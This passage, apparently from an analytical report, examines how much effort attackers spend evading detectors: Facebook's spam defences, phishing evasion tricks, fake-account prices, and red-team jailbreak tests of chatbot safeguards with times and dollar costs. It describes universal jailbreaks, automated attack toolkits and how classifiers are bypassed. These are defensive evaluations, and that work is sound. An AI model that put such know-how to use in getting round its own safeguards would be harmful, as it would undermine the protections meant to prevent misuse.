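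Criminals and contestants have different reasons to continue or stop. A phisher who finds a page that evades the detector can start making money from it, while a contestant may spend another month reducing the number of queries an attack needs in order to beat a rival. The phisher may also have to pay for accounts and risk arrest, whereas contestants get free feedback and are in no danger. In these respects, contests probably exaggerate how hard a typical phisher would try.

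These contests may understate how much effort attackers would put into a more valuable crime. A contest ends after a few weeks, but a criminal can continue for as long as the expected gain justifies the time and money. Microsoft also required the winners to publish their methods, and someone who had found a way past a bank's fraud detector would have little reason to disclose it for $2,500 in cloud credits.

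## Detectors in service and the prices attackers pay

Most of the evidence about how criminals attack detectors comes from the companies that fight them and from the markets where the criminals buy accounts, labour and tools.

### The attack cycle at Facebook

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by three Facebook engineers, Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the detectors that checked everything people did on the site, about 25 billion actions a day. The engineers wrote that attackers have "vast resources", including full-time skilled staff, hijacked accounts and networks of infected computers, but they gave no figures to support this. Facebook surely had more computing power than any spam gang, but it often had to classify an action within 50 milliseconds.

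The engineers credited the defender with two advantages. One was feedback from users, who mark messages as spam, delete posts and reject friend requests. The other was global knowledge. Facebook could see activity across the whole site, so it knew what was normal and could spot a pattern no single user would notice.

They divided the contest into four phases, which repeat:

| Phase | What happens | Who is in control | What Facebook tried to do |
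|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs undetected | Attacker | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it by building and loading new models faster |
| Defense | The response works, and the attacker has not noticed | Defender | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is changing the attack | Defender | Lengthen it by relying on features that are expensive to change |

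To hide its response, Facebook made a suspected phishing account's messages visible only to that account, so a phisher who checked whether they had appeared would learn nothing. The defender controls the last phase, even though the attacker does the work of preparing a new version, because the attacker earns nothing from the attack until that version is ready.

Attackers can easily change the text of a message. When Facebook filtered phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, the phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used the network addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to send them through networks of hijacked computers. A feature that slightly improves accuracy in a static test may therefore be less useful than one that takes an attacker a week to evade. However, features that are harder to evade can take longer to compute. Facebook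 updated simple counts within 15 milliseconds, but features that combined a whole day's activity could be a day old, and a new attack could run in the meantime.

Stein and colleagues often put speed ahead of accuracy. In their example, a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Waiting exposes 99,000 more users. Acting today wrongly flags an extra 1% of harmless messages, which is 10,000 mistakes if the detector checks a million of them before tomorrow, but about 250 million if it checks all 25 billion of Facebook's daily actions. Acting early is therefore better only if the detector covers a narrow slice of activity, such as private messages containing links. Facebook's engineers could restrict detectors in this way.

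They also plotted one phishing campaign hour by hour. The phisher began with a few accounts and sent messages that linked to a phishing page. Some recipients entered their passwords, and the phisher used their accounts to send more messages, so the campaign soon grew exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and began returning the accounts to their owners, and the volume fell. If a campaign doubles every hour, about half of its messages go out in the last hour before detection, so catching it one hour earlier would halve the total. The phisher gained most of the accounts through the attack, so an estimate of the phisher's resources made at the start would have been far too low.

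### Features that belong to other people

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Facebook detector that relies much more heavily on features that are hard for attackers to change. The detector computes more than 20,000 features for each account, largely from the people, groups and devices connected to it. A spammer decides how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. To change a feature based on these connections, the spammer would have to control many of them too.

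Before this detector, Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues knew of no reports of attackers adapting to this one in more than two years of use. Successful adaptation might go unreported, so they also checked random samples of accounts for a month and found no decline in the detector's performance.

Running the detector took 0.7% of Facebook's processing capacity, which must be far more computing power than most spammers can buy. Facebook still saved computing power overall, because the accounts it removed had been using its servers. Yet an estimated 3.8% of accounts, or 76 million on a network of two billion people, were still abusive, compared with 5.2% without the detector.

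The share of abusive accounts the detector caught also depended on which accounts the researchers tested. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, it caught 98% of the abusive accounts in a sample from the whole site, but only 50% among accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. The 50% figure is the better guide to what the detector added, because the early checks had removed the easy cases.

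### Cheap tricks against a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of detection that spam on Facebook has to get past. The first detects automation, such as scripts. The second checks whether the sender obtained access legitimately or is using a fake or stolen account. The third detects behaviour typical of spammers, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth examines content, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly fake may face a lower limit on how much it can send.

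The first layer is a serious obstacle to attacks that rely on many quick queries. The automated search that Nasr and colleagues used against chatbot filters, with up to 800 queries per goal, would need many accounts or a long time here. However, the description includes no figures for how much each layer stops, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how much the layers add to the cost of an attack.

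In another case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of sophisticated evasion in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which compares images of web pages with the sites that phishers imitate. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so a person had to review them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have designed to confuse the detector. The rest were unlike its training data for other reasons, such as a company's new logo.

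The tricks in those 100 pages were simple:

- 25 changed the style of the company's name.
- 23 blurred the logo, 20 cropped images, and 11 stretched the logo.
- 16 left out the company's name, and 13 left out the logo.
- 6 disguised the words "log in", for instance by misspelling them.

Other pages used a different logo, a patterned background or several overlapping forms. The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, which means that many pages combined tricks. Nothing suggested that the phishers had computed gradients, as white-box attackers do to find the most effective small changes. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain, since a finished page doesn't show how its author made it.

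The sample also excludes the most successful attacks, which is a more serious limitation. These pages made the detector uncertain. An attack that made it confident a page was harmless would have kept that page from being reviewed, so the page could not have been among the 9,174. The study is good evidence that phishers have some success with low-effort tricks, but it only weakly supports the claim that they use nothing better.

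### Attackers who study the detector

In *Adversaries sometimes compute gradients* (2024), the pseudonymous security practitioner 5stars217 replies that skilled attackers rely less on chance. 5stars217 writes that government-backed hackers steal detectors or find out how they work, and that some can call on university researchers and supercomputers. The author also trained a phishing detector on public data and found that adding HTML attributes meant for visually impaired users made it rate phishing pages as less suspicious. In another demonstration described in the post, a researcher built an offline copy of a detector and used it to get past the original.

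These demonstrations come from people who imitate attackers to test defences, and 5stars217 does not count criminal cases. They show that an attacker can copy a detector, but they do not show how many attackers have done so.

The market for access to security products provides better evidence. SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* (2025) describes ransomware operators who probe for ways into the company's own platform. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, explains that they want to test their malware against its detector. SentinelOne tries not to sell the detector to criminals, so they buy or rent access on forums. Some sellers offer test systems that they have cut off from SentinelOne, so the company never receives a copy of the malware its detector catches, which removes much of the defender's global knowledge.

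SentinelOne has a commercial interest in making attackers sound dangerous and, as Uren discloses, sponsors his newsletter. But police have found similar services. In May 2025, American and Dutch authorities took down four websites, including AVCheck.net. Criminals used such sites to test malware against real antivirus tools, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, linked the services to known ransomware groups.

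A customer of such a service can change a program, test it, and change it again until no detector flags it. This is an adaptive attack, even if it involves no gradients. A blurred logo on a phishing page could be the phisher's first idea or the twentieth version they tried. A simple trick therefore doesn't show that the attacker ignored the detector, and a static test can be misleading even if real attackers never use the mathematics in research papers.

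Some attackers also have salaries, so a lack of profit may not stop them. SentinelOne linked more than 1,000 job applications and about 360 false identities to North Koreans who were trying to get hired, some of them on its own intelligence team. Its security chief, Alex Stamos, suspects that every security company has a Chinese espionage team assigned to it, and that if the company stops the team one day, the team returns the next morning. This is an informed guess from someone who sees the attempts.

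Attackers with these resources may still prefer to avoid the detector. In March 2026, SentinelOne reported that attackers were relying less on individual malware families and more on blind spots in systems that companies trust. SentinelOne sells products meant to cover such blind spots, but its report is consistent with the job applications, since someone with an employee's password may not need malware.

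### A defender with mixed motives

Documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, suggest that a defender with enormous resources may choose not to use them. Reporters obtained the documents in 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces their articles. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated earning about $7 billion a year from the ads that most clearly looked fraudulent.

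Meta's detectors had flagged many of these advertisers. Meta banned an advertiser only if its system estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspected advertisers below that threshold. If we consider only wrongful bans and missed scammers, a 95% threshold makes sense when banning one honest advertiser is as bad as missing 19 scammers. According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures in the first half of 2025 that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million.

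Stein and colleagues counted user reports among Facebook's main advantages, but reports help only if the company acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about scam messages, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

The clearest evidence concerns advertisements from China, which brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. In the second half of that year, a special team at Meta cut the share of this revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Several policies changed at once, so this was not a controlled experiment. But Meta's effort is a more likely explanation than the attackers' resources, which can hardly have fallen and recovered within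 a year.

Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit, and said the China team was always meant to be temporary. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents concern one company, whose advertising business gives it an unusual conflict of interest; a mail provider, for example, earns nothing from the spam it delivers.

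The same documents are evidence that some attackers are rich. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together spent $67 million a month on advertisements. These attackers could outspend many companies that run detectors, though not Meta.

### What spam earned and what CAPTCHAs cost

Spammers in 2008 seem to have been much poorer. That spring, researchers from the University of California infiltrated part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in its messages to lead to a copy of the pharmacy site it advertised. In 26 days, the computers they observed sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails. Only 28 recipients tried to buy anything, and their orders would have come to $2,731.88. The researchers thought they observed about 1.5% of the network, which suggests that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day.

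At the going rate of about $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send those emails would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the revenue they would have brought in. After a typical split with the pharmacy, a spammer would have broken even only if the price of sending fell about twentyfold. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending the spam for themselves, at roughly the cost of employing two or three good programmers. The owners paid nothing for the infected computers, more than 75,000 of which connected to the researchers' small part of the network. The gang therefore had a great deal of computing power but probably not much money.

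Better mail filters made it much more expensive to reach an inbox. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox of the researchers' test accounts at Gmail, compared with one in 760 behind a commercial filter at their own department. At $80 per million messages sent, that is about $1.17 per inbox message at Gmail and 6 cents at the department. These figures come from a single campaign, but they suggest that most visits to the pharmacy site probably came from people with weaker filters. If every mail provider had filtered as well as Gmail, about 24,000 messages would have reached inboxes, and 44% of them would have had to produce a visit to account for the 10,522 visits recorded.

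Attackers could cheaply hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), found services that paid people to read the distorted letters and charged as little as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. In 2006, an advertisement had attracted bids of around $10 per thousand.

Software was a poor alternative to paid workers at the time. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of puzzles, while workers charge 50 cents per thousand solved. The program pays for itself only after 20 million successes, which would take more than 65 million attempts. A website could change its puzzles long before that. One program solved 18% of the puzzles reCaptcha was using in December 2009, and reCaptcha had replaced them by late January.

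Motoyama and colleagues explain that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles of attacker and defender. A spammer normally produces new messages and the defender has to recognise them, which is harder than producing them. With a CAPTCHA, the website produces new puzzles and the attacker has to recognise the letters. CAPTCHAs largely succeeded in blocking software, but attackers could still get through by hiring people to solve them. Software now reads distorted text much better than it did in 2010, so the comparison between software and human labour is out of date.

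### From the price of an account to the price of a message

Many platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index that tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the average verification in the year to July 2025 cost $4.93 in Japan, compared with 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the United Kingdom. SIM cards are expensive in Japan, and buying one requires photo identification.

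The Cambridge researchers also tried to buy verifications for American Facebook accounts. These worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another, mainly because platforms have learned to recognise virtual phone numbers. Write a for the price of a verification, v for the share that work, m for the number of messages that an account sends before the platform closes it, and d for the share of messages that the detector blocks. If the buyer also pays for verifications that fail, each delivered message costs

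a / (v × m × (1 − d)).

With the American average of 26 cents, and assumed values for m and d, the costs are as follows:

| Verifications that work | Messages before closure | Messages blocked | Cost per delivered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 90% | $0.14 |
| 21% | 20 | 90% | $0.62 |
| 90% | 5 | 90% | $0.58 |
| 90% | 20 | 99% | $1.44 |

Closing accounts after five messages instead of 20 quadruples the attacker's cost, as much as raising the message detector's detection rate from 90% to 97.5%. A test of the message detector alone would not show the effect of closing accounts sooner. A CAPTCHA at $1 per thousand would add only a tenth of a cent to the price of each account.

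Whether 14 cents per message is expensive depends on what the attacker is selling. The pharmacy campaign of 2008 would have earned about 26 cents per visitor to its site, so more than half the recipients would have had to click for it to break even. But a former Canadian army officer in the Reuters articles lost about $28,000 to a cryptocurrency scam that reached him through a friend's hijacked account. If every victim lost that much, one victim per 190,000 messages would cover the cost of the messages, or one per 19,000 if the detector blocked 99%. The time scammers spend persuading victims probably costs them far more than the accounts. A detector that is good enough to stop pill sellers can therefore have almost no effect on investment fraud.

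Prices can also reflect changes in motivation. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, both of which let users see which country a phone number comes from. The University of Cambridge researchers attribute this to demand from influence campaigns. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can use an account from any country.

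An evaluator can't interpret such a rise from the price alone, because better detection can also make accounts more expensive. When the price rises because buyers want more accounts, the number sold also rises, but it falls when the price rises because the platform has made accounts harder to create. The index also records how many verifications each seller has in stock, which helps but doesn't measure sales.

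### Attacks that nobody counts

Most field data come from operators, who see mainly the attacks they catch. If a company catches 1,000 attacks a month, it may have missed ten or ten thousand. A low count may mean that few people are attacking or that the detector misses most attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low numbers may not mean that evasion is rare, because a criminal who evades a fraud detector doesn't report it and the bank may not know.

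Caught attacks also understate attackers' skill, and more so as sophisticated attackers get better at evading detection. Suppose a company's detector faces 1,000 simple attacks and 100 sophisticated ones, and catches 95% of the simple attacks but only 5% of the sophisticated ones. The company will record 950 simple attacks and five sophisticated ones. Sophisticated attacks will then make up about 0.5% of recorded attacks, though they are 9% of all attacks and 66% of those that succeed.

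Evidence from the attackers' side avoids some of this bias. The researchers inside Storm could count every message their part of the network tried to send, including the roughly three-quarters that never reached a mail server. Market prices don't depend on what a detector catches either, but they leave out attackers who make their own tools. The Cambridge researchers say this makes government campaigns hard to see in their data.

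An operator can also look for missed attacks by checking random inputs, regardless of how the detector classified them. Xu and colleagues had people review 20,000 randomly chosen Facebook accounts every day, and used the reviews to estimate that 3.8% of accounts were still abusive. This works well for common kinds of abuse. But if an attacker uses only one account in a million, the sample will include one about once every 50 days, and the reviewer will still have to recognise it.

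## Tests that report how much effort an attack takes

Operators mostly see the attacks they catch, so they can't learn from their records how long a skilled person needs to get past a detector. They can find out by paying skilled people to try and timing them. Companies and government testers have done this mainly for chatbot safeguards, which usually combine training the model to refuse harmful requests, running learned classifiers on prompts and answers, and banning accounts that keep making such requests. Most published times are for the whole combination and don't show how much time the classifiers added.

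### From testers' hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company could turn such times into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The company is worried about attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a chatbot's help.

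Experts on that kind of harm first write a set of requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. A red team (testers paid to attack) then tries to get the chatbot to fulfil them. The testers can take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the company then plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. A curve is more informative than a single time because someone who gets one answer in an hour may need a week to get twenty.

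The company also has to make the testers try hard. It pays contractors a wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, drops those who do much worse than the others, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. It wants a red team that is more skilled than the average novice attacker, at least as well equipped, and well motivated.

The company doesn't ban testers' accounts during the test, because bans would keep interrupting it. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to replace the account to their total. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. If replacing an account takes six hours, a tester who worked for ten hours and would have lost two accounts gets a total of 22 hours.

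The company also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found attacks. Experts judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day, so a novice with a new jailbreak would get about three useful answers before the retraining. A tester could go through the whole list in one afternoon, so the company also retrains during the test after every three fulfilled requests.

Finally, the company combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the time the testers spent. The result is E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which is a random quantity because testers differ. If a novice would send an unprotected chatbot Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days, and with safeguards they take r/Q + E(r). The model assumes that the same answers give the same chance of success, only later:

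p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The expected harm per year is then

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long different attackers are willing to continue. Subtracting the harm expected if the chatbot didn't exist gives the harm it adds.

The calculation accounts for the number of attackers through a, their persistence through f, and their skill through p and the assumption that the testers are better than the attackers at evading safeguards. The red team measures only E. The company asks experts to estimate a, f and D, and gets p from experts and tests of what the unprotected model can do. The evaluation therefore measures the work an attack takes but relies on judgement for how many people would do it. Clymer and colleagues call the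 calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it better than no model.

The curve for p is important because many red-team tests leave it out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises tests that end as soon as harmful text appears, since they don't show whether anyone could act on the text.

### Casual and determined attackers

Suppose a chatbot could help novices carry out frauds that each cost victims $1 million. A novice would make one request a day, and requests after the 40th wouldn't help.

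| Requests fulfilled | Chance of success | Day reached without safeguards | Days spent evading safeguards | Day reached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 10% | 40 | 80 | 120 |

Casual attackers give up after 20 days, and determined ones after 120. The safeguards reduce a casual attacker's chance of success from 5% to 2%, but a determined attacker's chance stays at 10%. Without any chatbot, the chances would be 1% for a casual attacker and 4% for a determined one.

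If there are 100 casual attempts and five determined ones a year, the unprotected chatbot adds $4.3 million of expected harm and the safeguarded one adds $1.3 million, so the safeguards prevent 70% of the added harm. If there are instead 50 casual and 55 determined attempts, the figures are $5.3 million and $3.8 million, and the same safeguards prevent only 28%, even though the testers' curve is the same.

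Like Raff and colleagues' break-even formula, the model ignores the possibility that weak defences attract more attackers. It can also overstate how much safeguards help. If evading them for the first ten requests took 100 days, a casual attacker would have got almost nothing from the chatbot by day 20, but could have had a 1% chance of success by working without it. Unless attackers would waste their time this way, their modelled chance of success shouldn't fall below what it would be without the chatbot.

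Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release, because far more people can then look for weaknesses. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, so a response within one month would be in time. This result depends on attacks taking months and needing many answers, and they leave faster harms as an open problem. Spam is one such harm, since a spammer benefits from the first message that gets through.

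### Ten minutes and seven hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. Both tests used requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended categories. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

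The ratio compares two different tasks. The expert attacked the earlier system by exploiting a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding it. For the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack. If that attack became public and the company didn't fix the weakness, the next expert might again need only minutes. The increase therefore partly reflects how well the company had dealt with known attacks. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean inventing an attack had become 40 times as hard.

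The institute also found that the time varied widely with the company and the type of request. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers said it was about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Companies with similar models had very different results, which suggests that the defender's motivation matters at least as much as its technical ability.

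In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the test, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Citing OpenAI's documentation for the next model, GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

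The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in the earlier test suggest that a few hours of expert work could still defeat some of the best-defended systems in 2026. The shorter time for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the requests were in different categories.

All these times are for whole systems. Someone who talks a model out of refusing may still fail to get past the classifier that checks its answers. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* draws this distinction in its account of one dispute. Anthropic explains that when classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cyber request, an older, weaker model answers instead, so the remaining harm depends on that model's abilities and also on the share of requests the classifiers catch.

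### A price in dollars

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of attacks in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested four models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts chose. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of these areas.

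| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The counts understate the value of expertise, because the experts had half as many tries. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations worked, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An expert's try was therefore about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and if an expert charges $100 an hour, random search against Grok 4.5 is cheaper than an hour of the expert's time.

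The $58 leaves out the work of building the toolkit and inventing the techniques in it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this toolkit, if one exists. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were representative, as many as 300,000 of them might work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, so the limit doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker. The UK institute's experts had beaten pre-release versions of GPT-5.6, in some rounds within hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of such work would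 cost $2,000. OpenAI had fixed those attacks before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the comparison still shows how much the cost can depend on the type of attacker.

### Bug bounties and unfinished attempts

A single expert's time is weak evidence of how much attackers differ. Companies can involve many more people through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic used one to test a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, learned filters that check a chatbot's prompts and answers. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none of them found one. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests.

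In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version for about a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

Totals like these make the effort sound more impressive than it was. The average participant spent about 16 hours in the first programme and 11 in the second, so neither programme tested what one person could do with 3,000 hours. The payout in the second works out at about $15 an hour, which is unlikely to attract a specialist motivated by money. The results also don't establish that the prototype was harder to break than the later version. If it had been equally weak, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, there would still have been a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

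Participants in both programmes had to beat the whole system. In a separate test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, Anthropic found that adding the classifiers to the model reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That result does isolate the effect of the classifiers, but it comes from a static test.

Bounties can also make an attack easier than it would be in practice. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers submit an answer as often as every five minutes, without penalty, and see how it scored. A novice outside the test gets no score and may lose weeks by following a wrong answer.

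As in LLMail-Inject, average times leave out the people who never succeeded. Suppose five testers attack a filter. Three succeed after two, four and six hours, and two give up after ten. The average for the three who succeeded is four hours, but the median over all five is six hours, however long the other two would have needed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses survival analysis, a statistical method for such unfinished observations. The paper treats an attack as a search with a limited budget and plots how the share of successful attacks grows as the search continues.

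The fastest attackers may matter more than the median one. If each tester's time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of seven hours, the fastest of ten independent testers will need 42 minutes on average. By then the ten will have worked an average of seven hours in total, the same as one tester working alone, but the defender will have had much less time to respond.

### Reuse and automation

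An attack that takes hours to find can take only minutes to use. If an expert spends seven hours finding one at $200 an hour, discovery costs $1,400, or $1.40 per person if 1,000 people use the attack. The defender can prevent this reuse by fixing the weakness before the attack spreads, so a seven-hour discovery time protects a company that retrains its classifiers every day much more than one that takes a month.

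Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company also watches the black market for jailbreaks. If the price falls below what a novice might pay, the company buys jailbreaks and uses them to retrain its safeguards. This works only while sellers will deal with strangers. Even then, a seller could keep a copy or sell to several buyers before the company notices.

Testers are also automating some of their work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that sets up and runs attacks from instructions in ordinary language. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout, and around 85% of the attacks succeeded. The paper compares this with a usual workflow that takes weeks. This is its only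 case, and the target was an open model, so the paper is better evidence of saved labour than of an ability to beat strong detectors.

Once software searches for attacks, hours of expert time no longer measure effort well. An attack that used to take a specialist a week may now take a beginner an afternoon and some money for computing time.

### Why an attack cost needs a date

The computing part of that cost is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold and cites others ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

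The published cost of an attack goes out of date sooner when software can do more of the work. Suppose one attack costs $1,000 in model use and $1,000 in expert labour, while another costs $1,900 in model use and $100 in labour. If model use becomes 13 times cheaper over a year and labour costs stay the same, the first attack will cost $1,077 and the second $246. If model use becomes only five times cheaper, the second will cost $480. In either case, an attacker who expects to earn $500 would find neither attack worthwhile today, but would find the second worthwhile next year.

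These calculations assume that the cost of attacking falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions. Roodman and Bye measured performance in mathematics, science and games, and nobody has shown that jailbreaking follows the same trend. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, by about 75-fold a year when models first reach that level and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that needs the newest models is therefore likely to get cheaper faster than one that older models can carry out.

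Cheaper models help defenders too. A mail provider could run a much better filter at the same price a year later. The attacker would then face a different detector, so the old measurement of attack effort would no longer apply.

A new version isn't always harder to attack, though. Timm and colleagues, who date their results to the week of 13 July 2026, also tested Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they included about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.
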